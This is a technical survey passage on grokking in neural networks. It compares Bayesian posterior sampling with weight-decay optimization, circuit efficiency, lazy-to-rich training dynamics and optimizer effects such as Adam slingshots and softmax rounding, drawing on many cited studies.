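Now suppose that the prior draws each weight independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Its density is proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²/2σ²), and multiplying by exp(−nL(θ)) gives the posterior for n training examples. Minus the logarithm of the posterior density, divided by n, is

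L(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2nσ²) + a constant

This is the penalized loss with γ = 1/(nσ²), so the weights that minimize it have the highest posterior density. With 4,000 examples and a decay strength of 10^−4, the matching prior has a variance of 2.5. Programmers choose the spread of the starting weights separately, so the prior implied by weight decay may differ from the one that defines prior mass in the Bayesian theory.

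In many dimensions, the peak of a distribution is far from a typical draw. The prior density is highest where every weight is zero, but if a network has 400,000 weights and σ is 0.1, the squared weights add up to about 4,000, so nearly every random draw has a norm between 63.0 and 63.5. A sampler returns networks with norms in this narrow range, whereas a minimizer shrinks the weights toward zero as far as it can while still fitting the training data.

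Many grokking experiments use AdamW, whose weight decay matches a Gaussian prior only approximately. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, and AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step without this division. When training settles, the shrinkage balances the rescaled gradient instead of the true one. Each weight then has, in effect, its own prior width, which depends on the gradients it has received. AdamW therefore may not settle at the peak of the posterior for any Gaussian prior fixed in advance.

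### Learning to add from one example

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) shows grokking in a model with two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so it adds correctly when both weights are 1. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and any two weights that sum to 2 fit it. Starting from (−1, 1), gradient descent quickly reaches (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights to (1, 1), the pair with the smallest norm among those that fit.

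Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the decay strength is 10^−4, and the loss has a curvature of 1 along the direction that changes the sum of the weights. Each step multiplies the error in the sum by about 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. The difference between the weights doesn't affect the training loss, so only weight decay acts on it, and each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.1 × 10^−4 = 0.99999.

| Quantity | Factor per step | Steps to shrink by a factor of e | Final value with decay | Value in a posterior sample |
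|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the sum | 0.9 | About 10 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Difference between the weights | 0.99999 | About 100,000 | 0 | Random, with the prior's variance |

The model fits its training example within a few dozen steps but takes hundreds of thousands of steps to add correctly. The two rates differ by a factor of 10,000, which is the curvature divided by the decay strength.

Running the sampler longer never makes posterior samples add correctly. If the prior gives each weight a variance of 1, a sample that fits the training data exactly has weights 1 + z and 1 − z, where z is random with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Its answer to 3 + 5 is then 8 − 2z, which is typically off by about 1.4.

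The memorizing weights (0, 2) correspond to z = −1, and about one posterior sample in six lies at least that far from (1, 1). If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, gradient descent without decay produces exact posterior samples in this model, because it corrects the sum of the weights and leaves their random difference unchanged. The model on the plateau is therefore a typical posterior sample, and it generalizes by moving to the posterior's peak at (1, 1).

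Zhang and colleagues found the reverse for modular addition, where the network on the plateau was far from the states with the most volume. So the same training curves can occur whether the network on the plateau is near the bulk of the posterior or far from it. The linear model adds correctly with only one pair of weights, so correct addition has no volume among the pairs that fit the training data, whereas a transformer can compute addition with an enormous number of weight settings.

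### A proof for linear regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that this kind of delay occurs in ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) when there are more weights than training examples. They showed that the model fits the training data early, does badly on held-out data for a long time and finally generalizes. Earlier theories lacked parts of this account, such as a proof that poor generalization persists or that it ends.

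The proof splits the weights into a part that affects the training predictions and a part that doesn't. Gradient descent fits the first part at a speed set by the data. The second part starts at a random value, and only weight decay changes it, multiplying it by 1 − ηγ at each step. The time to generalize is therefore inversely proportional to the decay strength, while the bound on the time to fit doesn't depend on it. In the paper's standard simulation, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights and a decay strength of 10^−4, the formulas predict that the model fits the training data before roughly step 1,500 and generalizes after roughly step 12,000.

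The model learns little in this simulation. The correct weights have a total norm of 1 and the inputs are small, so a model that always outputs zero would have a held-out loss of 0.001. Xu and colleagues count any loss below 0.01 as generalization. With only 100 examples for 1,000 weights, the trained model can recover about a tenth of the correct weights' squared norm, which lowers the loss to about 0.0009. The loss starts at about 1, and nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the effect of the random starting weights.

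Xu and colleagues describe grokking in this setting as a change "from a misspecified to a well-specified prior". The starting distribution has an expected squared norm of 1,000, while the correct weights have a squared norm of 1. A large improvement from decay requires a prior that is far too wide, as this one is. If the correct weights had come from the same distribution as the starting weights, decay to zero would have only halved the error in the unconstrained directions, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw.

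### Lower norm at zero loss

In a neural network, the parameters with zero training loss usually form a curved surface. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training still has a fast phase and a slow one in this case. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, as the decay strength γ goes to zero. The network first follows the path it would take without decay, until it reaches a surface where the gradient of the training loss is zero. At times of order 1/γ, it then drifts along this surface in the direction that lowers the parameter norm fastest.

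Weight decay pulls the weights straight toward the origin. The loss gradient cancels the part of that pull that would move them off the zero-loss surface and raise the training loss, so only the pull along the surface remains. Musat independently proved a similar result by showing that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the surface as the weights approach it.

The effect of vanishingly weak weight decay depends on the order in which you take the limits. If you fix the training time and let the decay strength go to zero, the network ends where it would have ended without decay. If you train forever at each decay strength and then let the strength go to zero, it ends at a solution with lower norm. Boursier and colleagues identify grokking with cases where these two endpoints differ. Which endpoint a real network is near therefore depends on when training stops.

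Weaker decay also corresponds to a wider prior, because γ = 1/(nσ²). In the linear model, as the prior widens, the peak stays close to the solution with the smallest norm, while typical samples spread further from it. So with weak decay, training takes longer to reach the peak, and the peak is less representative of a typical sample.

An experiment by Boursier and colleagues shows how a low norm can produce a simpler function. They trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The full table was a sum of three simple patterns, each the product of a row and a column of numbers. The model represented its table as the product of two smaller tables, so a lower weight norm tended to mean fewer patterns. It fitted the known entries by about time 1, using too many patterns. From about time 100 all but three began to fade, and by about time 10,000 the model had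 recovered the hidden table.

Musat tested the idea on addition modulo 37 by removing the fitting phase. The simulation recalculates the output layer of a two-layer network at every step to keep the training loss at exactly zero, so only the first layer has to be learned. Held-out accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps but became perfect after about 2,000, and the first layer arranged the numbers in circles, as trained networks do. At the simulation's step size, decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of e in 1,000 steps. The delay can therefore occur without noise or any remaining error on the training data.

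Both proofs leave out cross-entropy, the most common training loss for these tasks. A network that already answers every training example correctly can always lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its scores, so without weight decay the weights grow forever and never reach a zero-loss surface. Boursier and colleagues exclude this case, and Musat lists it as a limitation. The theorems therefore don't cover the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, among others.

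The proofs also don't show that networks with lower norms do better on held-out data. The drift reaches points where no small move along the surface lowers the norm, but points farther away may have lower norms, and even the network with the lowest norm may generalize badly.

Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, give an extreme example in linear regression. Almost all the correct weights are zero, there are far more weights than examples, and the labels contain no noise. They construct a family of penalties that mix the sum of the weights' absolute values with the largest absolute value. As the mixture passes a critical point, the best weights under the penalty go from exactly correct to no better than a model that always predicts zero. The relative training error is negligible on both sides of that point.

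*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes experiments in which penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights produced grokking, often while the L2 norm grew. Each of these penalties corresponds to a prior with a different shape, just as the L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Reaching the posterior's peak therefore helps only if the prior suits the task.

### Why the generalizing circuit can be cheaper

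In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason why an L2 penalty suits modular addition. A network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the cross-entropy loss falls as the gap between the right answer's logit and the others grows. Weight decay penalizes the weights needed to produce that gap. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. When two circuits fit the training data equally well, training can lower the penalized loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

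In their account, grokking requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. They tested this in a simulation where gradient descent could adjust the strengths of two fixed tables of answers. Each strength was the product of two numbers. The gradient on either number is proportional to the other, so a strength that starts from small numbers grows slowly.

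With both conditions in place, the generalizing table started to grow substantially only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing table. When Varma and colleagues made the generalizing table less efficient, it never grew. When they made both tables learn at the same speed, the delay disappeared. Because they built both conditions into the simulation, it shows that these conditions are enough for grokking but not that real networks meet them.

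"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicts a critical dataset size, much like the crossover in the free-energy estimate. A memorizing circuit should need more weight norm for each new example, while a generalizing circuit should not, so memorizing should be more efficient below that size and generalizing more efficient above it.

To check this, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized, and others on large datasets, where they checked that more than 95 percent of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. At equal scores, the norm of the memorizing networks increased with the number of examples, while the norm of the generalizing networks stayed the same. Efficiency varied considerably between individual networks, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing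 ones.

Under a Gaussian prior, a circuit that gives the same scores with a smaller norm has a higher prior density. Ranking circuits by efficiency therefore compares their peak densities, not how much parameter space each kind of circuit fills. Generalizing circuits could be more efficient even on a task where memorizing circuits have more posterior mass.

### Taking training data away

The account predicts that a network will stop generalizing if you remove enough of its training data, an effect Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training on a small part of it. The networks kept generalizing when enough examples were left, but below a threshold, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero.

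Ungrokking requires no new examples, unlike the forgetting that often happens when networks train on new tasks. The network already answered every sum in the smaller dataset correctly, so errors on the training data cannot have pushed it away from the generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues also found the same threshold across a wide range of decay strengths, and the accuracy curves almost overlapped. They had predicted this, because decay strength affects how fast training moves but not which circuit is more efficient.

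Ungrokking is evidence that the data and the penalty, rather than the network's history, determine where training eventually ends. When a network that has learned the addition rule is trained further on a small enough dataset, it ends up memorizing, like a network never trained on the full table, even though the rule still fits every remaining example. This is what you would expect from a process whose end point doesn't depend on where it started, and it answers part of the old objection that networks rarely return to memorizing after they grok.

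If training stops earlier, the network's history still matters. Just above the threshold, a network that starts from random weights can keep memorizing for a very long time, while one that learned the full table and then moved to the same smaller dataset would keep generalizing. So two networks training on the same data with the same weight decay can differ at the same step in whether they generalize.

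Even if the result of training doesn't depend on the starting point, training isn't necessarily sampling from the posterior, because a minimizer that reaches the lowest penalized loss has the same property. The threshold doesn't distinguish the two possibilities either. Varma and colleagues estimated it at somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 sums, while the free-energy estimate, which compares posterior mass instead of peak height, is 8p, or 904 examples. Given that these estimates come from different networks, they are close enough that either posterior mass or peak height could set the threshold.

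Varma and colleagues also looked for partial generalization, which they call semi-grokking. Near the threshold, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with both, depending on how scores grow with the weights. In their simple model, multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. If two equally efficient circuits each supply half of the score, their total squared norm is 2 × (1/2)^(2/κ) times that of a single circuit that supplies all of it. This factor is 0.5 for κ = 1, so weight decay favors the mixture. For κ = 3 it is 1.26, so weight decay favors a single circuit, and training should end with only one.

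Varma and colleagues trained 10 networks with different random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 networks ended with clearly partial generalization, and one of them reached 83 percent accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partial cases would also have generalized further with longer training. Semi-grokking is thus much weaker evidence than ungrokking about where training would eventually settle.

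The same runs support the suspicion that the apparent boundary between grokking and not grokking depends partly on when researchers stop training. Some of these networks grokked after millions of epochs of training on 12 to 16 percent of the table, whereas none of the networks that Opus and Lu trained on 25 percent grokked within 40,000 epochs. The two groups may have used different networks, though.

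### Is there a right weight norm?

An older account relates generalization to the norm itself. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues minimized training loss at each fixed weight norm, then plotted training and test loss against the norm. The training curve is L-shaped, because loss falls as the norm grows and then stays near zero. The test curve is U-shaped, with its lowest loss at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with a large norm therefore fits its training data almost at once, but generalizes only after its norm has fallen to the range where test loss is low.

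If weight decay alone shrinks the weights from norm w₀ to the zone's norm w_c, the delay is

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ) steps

If a network starts at twice the right norm and trains at the learning rate of 0.0003 that Liu and colleagues used in a small test problem, weight decay should take about 77,000 steps to halve the norm at a strength of 0.03 and 2,300 steps at a strength of 1. In their experiments, the network generalized after a long delay with the weaker decay, after a shorter delay with the stronger decay, and never without decay.

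On modular addition, the delay was inversely proportional to the decay strength over about two orders of magnitude. On handwritten digits, this held only for stronger decay. Networks with very weak decay generalized sooner than this relationship predicts, which suggests that something besides decay was also moving them. The proportionality supports the view that decay sets the speed, but it isn't evidence for the norm zone in particular, because Boursier and colleagues' theorem gives the same timescale without one.

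*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* gives some evidence that networks grok once their weights shrink to a fixed size. Five networks of the same width but different designs took different amounts of time to grok, yet the typical weight size when they did was 0.0219, with a spread of 0.0032. However, the weights in these experiments shrank quickly and then levelled off, and the networks grokked near the bottom of that decline. Anything that happens late in such a run happens at a similar weight size, so the agreement is weaker evidence for a threshold than it appears.

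*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* provides a better test by holding the norm fixed. Networks grokked at every norm tested, so within that range grokking doesn't require the norm to decrease, and no threshold separates networks that can generalize from those that can't. The delay before grokking grew exponentially with the norm. Larger weights do change more slowly relative to their size at a given learning rate, but that should lengthen the delay only roughly in proportion to the norm or its square. The norm itself therefore seems to affect how quickly networks grok.

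In other experiments, networks grokked while their weight norm rose. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) both report this on modular arithmetic without weight decay. In the latter, the networks that generalized ended with larger norms than they started with. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Golechha found the same on handwritten digits and film reviews and concluded that the norm accompanies grokking without causing it. Zhang and colleagues' WanD optimizer also reached generalizing solutions at a high norm. Even Liu and colleagues induced grokking on molecules without weight decay, which they attribute to some implicit pressure in training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from such cases that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

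*Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) makes the weaker claim that a falling weight norm is sufficient for grokking, partly because the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises. Ungrokking counts against this claim if circuit efficiency is the right explanation for ungrokking. Below the critical dataset size, the memorizing circuit needs smaller weights than the generalizing one, so pressure toward small weights makes the network worse on held-out data.

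Rising norms are weaker evidence against the idea of efficiency, which compares norms at equal scores. Without weight decay, cross-entropy makes the scores grow throughout training, so the norm can rise even as the network moves to a circuit that needs less norm per unit of score. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses a linear classifier that behaves this way. Under plain gradient descent, its norm grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction approaches that of the smallest-norm classifier that separates the two classes by a given margin.

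To test whether networks that grok without weight decay also become more efficient, researchers would have to measure the norm relative to the scores, not the norm alone. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete for these networks. They speculate that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, and that the speed of grokking depends on the combined effect of this preference and weight decay.

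## Whose posterior: the real network's or the infinitely wide one's?

Some networks grok without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause of the delay. One explanation is that a network at first hardly changes its internal features and behaves like a linear model, which can fit the training data but not generalize. It learns features that suit the task only later. The linear model has its own Bayesian posterior, which can differ greatly from the real network's. A network on the plateau could be close to a correct sample from the linear model's posterior.

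### A network that hardly changes

In lazy training, the weights move so little that a linear approximation describes their effect. If w₀ is the list of starting weights and f(w, x) is the network's output for input x, then

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. These numbers act as features of the input. They can depend on x in complicated ways, but they stay fixed during training, so the output is linear in the weights. This approximation is called the network's linearization at initialization. It measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their features, which is called the neural tangent kernel. In rich training, the features change.

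Networks are lazier when they are wider, start with larger weights, or have their output multiplied by a large constant. If that constant is 100, a change of 0.01 before the multiplication changes the final output by 1, so the weights hardly need to move. Under the usual scaling, an infinitely wide network is exactly linear in its weights throughout training.

### Sampling by optimizing

For a linear model with noise-free labels, gradient descent can draw exact samples from the posterior. Suppose that the model has more weights than training examples and that its starting weights w₀ come from a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training examples' feature lists to the weights. Training therefore changes only the part of w₀ that affects the training predictions. Let P be the projection that picks out this part, and let w* be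 the smallest weights that fit the data. Training without weight decay ends at

w = w* + (I − P)w₀

If we take the starting distribution as the prior and condition on the labels, the labels fix the first part of the weights at w* and carry no information about the rest, which keeps its prior distribution. A posterior sample is therefore w* + (I − P)z, where z is a fresh draw from the prior. The trained weights have the same distribution, so every training run returns one exact posterior sample. This result is known as sample-then-optimize, and it generalizes the two-weight model of addition. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) gives the full posterior for noisy labels, which reduces to the same distribution as the noise goes to zero.

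Without weight decay, such a model never groks. Miller and colleagues saw this in linear regression with four weights and two training points. The model grokked with a penalty on the weights, but without one it had not grokked after a million epochs.

A wide network matches this model exactly if only its output layer trains. The hidden layers then supply fixed random features, and the posterior is that of the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used. If all the layers train, the match is only approximate. Changes to the hidden weights add features to the linearized model, but the starting function has no random component along these features, so separate runs vary less than posterior samples should. Some experiments also subtract the network's starting output, so that every run begins at zero. In the infinitely wide limit with squared error, all of these runs end at the same function,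 which is the posterior's average and, because the posterior is Gaussian, also its peak.

### A posterior that cannot add

Sample-then-optimize would explain the plateau if the linearized model's posterior generalizes badly on modular addition. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for kernel methods that treat the numbers as interchangeable symbols, as an untrained network does. Such a method can't achieve a small average error over all possible inputs unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of them, however large the modulus. The paper also proves that the tangent kernel of a moderately wide network can still fit the training data perfectly, so lazy training can memorize a training set that is too small for it to generalize from.

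In a wide two-layer network that receives the two numbers separately, the kernel treats two sums as similar only to the extent that they share a number in the same position. Training on 5 + 3 = 8 therefore raises the score of 8 for other sums that begin with 5. But each answer appears only once in each row of the addition table, so 8 is wrong for all of those sums. The right answer to a held-out sum never appears among the training sums in its row or column, so it gets one of the lowest average scores. A posterior sample adds random variation to these scores, which brings its accuracy closer to chance. Neither the average scores nor the sample favors addition over other ways of completing the table.

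In the volume map of modular arithmetic, however, generalizing solutions fill most of a finite transformer's low-loss volume. Both results can be true because they concern the posteriors of different networks. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, wider networks need more data to learn features, so with a fixed dataset, a sufficiently wide network sampled from its posterior has learned none. A plateau network could therefore be typical of the infinitely wide network's posterior but very unusual under its own.

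Mohamadi and colleagues also have a positive result for finite networks. They consider a version of the task in which the network receives a, b and c and has to indicate whether a + b equals c. Any two-layer network that fits the training data, as measured by squared error, and whose largest weight is small enough generalizes from roughly a 1/p share of the p³ possible triples, however it was trained. A sampler that drew weights from a suitably small box and kept only those with almost no training error should therefore also find generalizing networks. This agrees with the volume map, although the required box may be smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues used.

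### Do real networks stay lazy until they fit?

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether memorizing networks are lazy by tracking the tangent kernel of two-layer networks during training on modular addition. The kernel barely changed before the networks fitted the training data and changed drastically afterwards. They report that simple transformers also leave the lazy regime only after overfitting.

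Other evidence on transformers conflicts with this. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar and colleagues compared the one-layer transformer from Nanda and colleagues' experiments with its linearization. The two soon diverged, but the transformer still grokked. They attribute the early divergence to weight decay, which shrinks every weight and so quickly changes the features. They conclude that a move from lazy to rich training is a sufficient but not necessary cause of delayed generalization.

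So during the plateau, the network whose internals researchers understand best is not simply a sample from the linearized posterior. Even where the early match is good, it can't last through the plateau if a circuit is forming. The linearized posterior describes two-layer networks well around the time they first fit their data, and less accurately as their features change.

Repeating Mingard and colleagues' comparison on modular addition would test this directly. Many networks, stopped when they first fit the training sums, should produce held-out answers with about the same frequencies as the Gaussian process. Agreement would support the view that training samples solutions in proportion to the infinitely wide network's prior, even though both the networks and the Gaussian process would be memorizing. The agreement should disappear if training continued until the networks grokked.

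### Turning the delay up and down

Kumar and colleagues' main experiments use a task simple enough to analyse. The network has to learn the square of the input's component along one hidden direction, but its initial features favour linear functions over quadratic ones. With D input dimensions, a lazy network, which roughly keeps its initial features, needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100. Grokking is possible between these two amounts, where there are too few examples for the initial features but enough for learned ones.

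They trained these networks by plain gradient descent without weight decay. Test loss rose at first because the networks were fitting the training data with a linear function. It fell once the neurons had turned toward the hidden direction. The weight norm increased throughout. To control the delay, they multiplied the output by a constant α and adjusted the learning rate so that the outputs initially changed at the same speed for every α. Large values of α made the delay longer, and small values removed it.

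The same control worked in more familiar settings. *Omnigrok* had produced a delay on handwritten digits by using large starting weights, and a small α removed it without shrinking those weights. This suggests that large weights cause grokking because they make a network lazy, not because good solutions have a particular norm. In the two-layer networks, tripling the starting weights had about the same effect as multiplying α by nine.

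In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, Kumar and colleagues played the two controls against each other:

| Output scale α | Weight decay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long |
| 0.5 | 5 | None |
| 1.4 | 5 | Long again |

These experiments also count against the idea that training samples functions in proportion to their prior when it first fits the data. The output scale α doesn't change which answer a classifier scores highest, so it doesn't change the prior probability of any function or the posterior that requires correct training answers. If training sampled from that posterior when it first fit the data, the same share of networks would generalize at every α. Instead, networks with a small α generalize at about the time they fit the data, while networks with a large α memorize first. This argument applies only to the posterior that requires correct training answers, because a posterior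 defined by low loss does change with α.

### Two biases, one early and one late

Unlike the output-scale experiments, *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for when a network should leave the lazy regime. The proof covers homogeneous networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c.

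Let α now be the scale of the starting weights and γ the strength of the decay. At first the weights shrink like αe^(−γt) but keep almost the same direction. While they are large, a tiny change of direction changes the output a great deal, so the network can fit the data with nearly its initial features. This stops working once the shrinking has used up the factor α, which happens at about

t = (1/γ) × ln α

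Raising the starting scale from 10 to 100 thus doubles the wait. In Liu and colleagues' account, the norm has to fall into a favourable range, which gives a similar logarithm for a different reason. In a homogeneous network, every classifier available at one norm is available at every other, so the norm alone can't determine which networks can generalize.

The theorem also explains why the change can be sudden. For any small fraction c, if α is large enough, the network still acts as a kernel classifier at (1 − c) times the transition time and has left the kernel regime by (1 + c) times it. Lyu and colleagues trained a network on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 97, and it reached perfect training accuracy within a million steps. Held-out accuracy stayed near chance, then jumped to 100 percent after roughly ten times as many steps. With their learning rate of 0.002 and decay strength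 of 10^−4, decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of e in 5 million steps, which is the right order of magnitude for the delay.

The proof assumes that the network's output starts at zero, so the early solution is not a random draw. For classification, this solution is the kernel classifier that separates the training classes by the widest margin for its norm. After the transition, the real network moves toward a solution that satisfies the same kind of condition for its own weights. Smaller weights have a higher density under a Gaussian prior, so the theorem describes a move from a peak of the linearized model's posterior to something like a peak of the real network's posterior. Neither solution is a typical sample from its posterior.

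Leaving the lazy regime helps only when the bias of late training suits the task better than the bias of early training. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the early solution generalizes and the late one doesn't. Test accuracy reached 100 percent along with training accuracy, stayed there, and later dropped suddenly. They call this "misgrokking".

### What makes the features appear

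It is not obvious what signal could teach a network better features once it has fitted its training data. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives such a signal for two-layer networks and divides training into three stages.

In the first stage, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features. This is essentially the output-layer training for which sample-then-optimize holds, except that weight decay pulls the output weights toward the posterior's average. Weight decay also keeps the output weights slightly too small, which leaves a small error in the fit. That error depends on the correct answers and produces a hidden-layer gradient proportional to the decay strength.

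In the second stage, this gradient moves each hidden neuron separately toward features that correlate more strongly with the answers. Tian proves that when the modulus is odd, the neurons square their input, and the whole addition table is available, the only stable end points are single-frequency waves. Nanda and colleagues found these waves in a trained transformer. In the third stage, the neurons begin to affect each other. Those with similar features push each other apart, and the gradient concentrates on frequencies that no neuron has learned yet.

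The signal at the end of the first stage is inversely proportional to the network's width, so an infinitely wide network would learn no features and never grok. In this account, grokking therefore depends on the real network's finite width.

Tian tested weight decay on addition modulo 71, with 2,016 training sums and 15 seeds. Networks with a decay strength of 0.0002 grokked, and networks without decay did not. But Tian doesn't consider decay necessary, because the hidden layer can receive a useful gradient while the output layer is still fitting. If the fitting takes long enough, as it may with plain gradient descent, features can start to form before that gradient disappears. This could explain why Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without decay. The theory doesn't yet predict how long the transitions between stages take.

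It does predict how much data the useful features need. About p log p of the p² sums are enough to keep the single-frequency solutions stable, so the required share of the table falls as the modulus p grows. Tian's experiments closely match this prediction. Between p = 149 and p = 397 the share should fall by 55 percent, but Bi and colleagues found no significant change over that range in transformers. The share in Mohamadi and colleagues' guarantee for classification scales as p^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so it would fall by about 28 percent. The mismatch between these theories and Bi and colleagues' results could come from the architecture, since the theories describe two-layer networks, or from Bi and colleagues' limit on training steps.

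### Do Bayesian learners show the delay too?

If a method that computes posteriors explicitly also groks, the delay may seem to belong to Bayesian inference itself. Miller and colleagues found such cases with Gaussian processes. The clearest is regression on a sine wave, where the kernel has only two adjustable settings, its amplitude and a length scale that determines how quickly the function can vary. For any fixed kernel, a formula gives the exact posterior in one calculation. Training adjusts the two settings to increase

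log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (N/2) log 2π

where y contains the N training labels, X the inputs, and K their covariances under the prior, including label noise. The first term rewards fit and the second penalizes complexity. The whole expression is the log probability density that the prior gives to the training labels, so it plays the role of log P(S).

Miller and colleagues started the optimization from three points, and the delay appeared only when the initial kernel fitted the data well but was too complex. At every step of that run, the predictions came from an exact posterior. The delay came from the search for a better prior, which produced a sequence of different posteriors with no delay within any one of them. A network that slowly changes its tangent kernel is more like this case than like a slow sampler.

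Miller and colleagues also used Gaussian processes for classification. In one task, only three of forty input numbers mattered. Over training, the kernel stopped depending on the irrelevant inputs, and accuracy on new data rose late. When they removed the complexity term, the delayed improvement disappeared. The posterior has no exact formula in classification, so these runs adjusted the kernel and an approximate posterior together. Miller and colleagues note that this makes the measured complexity hard to compare between steps.

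Their variational neural network keeps the prior fixed. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, here a bell curve over the weights, and adjusts it to bring it closer to the true posterior. The network first reduced its error and then its complexity, and it grokked while complexity was falling fastest. When a starting point led to a longer delay before grokking, the network spent more time at low error and high complexity. The delay therefore occurs while the approximation is being fitted.

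Qchohi and Rossi tracked the approximate posterior through grokking in a six-layer transformer. Each input contained several solved examples of ax + by modulo p, and the network had to infer a and b to answer a new case. They measured epistemic uncertainty, the extent to which networks sampled from the approximate posterior disagree. This disagreement peaked before held-out accuracy rose and collapsed as the transformer grokked. Measuring it requires no held-out answers, so it could help detect the transition.

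Their analysis of a linear model shows where such a delay can come from. The model has d weights and n examples, with d smaller than n, and variational inference moves a bell curve toward the posterior. The bell curve converges exponentially to the exact posterior, which in this analysis is centred on the correct weights. Let r = d/n, let σ² be the noise variance and τ² the prior variance. Late in training, the test error lags behind the training error by about

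Δt = ln(1/(1 − √r)) / [(n/σ²)(1 − √r)² + 1/τ²]

If the prior term is negligible, raising r from 0.25 to 0.81 makes the lag 83 times longer. The training inputs barely vary along the slowest directions, and errors in these directions affect predictions on new inputs more than on training inputs. This model has more examples than weights, so it has no separate memorizing solution. It therefore illustrates a lag but doesn't reproduce the plateau of modular addition.

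The data, the prior and the noise level determine this model's exact posterior, so it is available from the start. It already generalizes well at step zero, before the bell curve has moved. The transformer's fall in uncertainty likewise reflects a change in the approximation, not in an exact posterior.

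## Can the optimizer alone produce the delay?

In the Bayesian examples, the delay came from the procedure that fitted the posterior. Several groups trace grokking in ordinary networks to similar causes, such as the rule that updates the weights or the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Neither is part of the prior or the likelihood, so if changing one of them determines whether a network generalizes, training can't be sampling from the posterior both with and without the change.

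### Slingshots

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay, much like the original run by Power and colleagues. The network fitted the training data by about step 300, but held-out accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, training went through repeated cycles, which they call slingshots. In each cycle, the last layer's weights grew rapidly while the network's internal features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and the features changed quickly while the last layer stopped growing. Held-out accuracy usually rose around these spikes.

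Slingshots appeared with Adam and similar optimizers but not with SGD. Adam changes each weight by

η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the weight's gradient, v a running average of the squared gradient, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. As long as a steady gradient is much larger than ε, the step is about η, so even tiny gradients can produce full-sized steps. When Thilak and colleagues raised ε from 10^−8 to 10^−5, the slingshots disappeared, and the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 steps.

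Raising ε doesn't isolate the effect of the spikes, because it also slows training. For a steady gradient of 10^−8, the larger ε makes each step about 500 times smaller. Thilak and colleagues also found that weight decay led to similar generalization much sooner, without clear slingshots. So slingshots may help a network leave the plateau, but grokking doesn't require them.

### Rounding errors in the loss

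The cross-entropy loss uses softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To avoid huge numbers, software first subtracts the largest score from all of them, so the sum becomes 1 plus some small terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about 6 × 10^−8 to 1 gives exactly 1. The small terms are therefore lost to rounding once the right answer's score leads the others' combined score (the log of their summed exponentials) by about 16.6. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the right answer's score.

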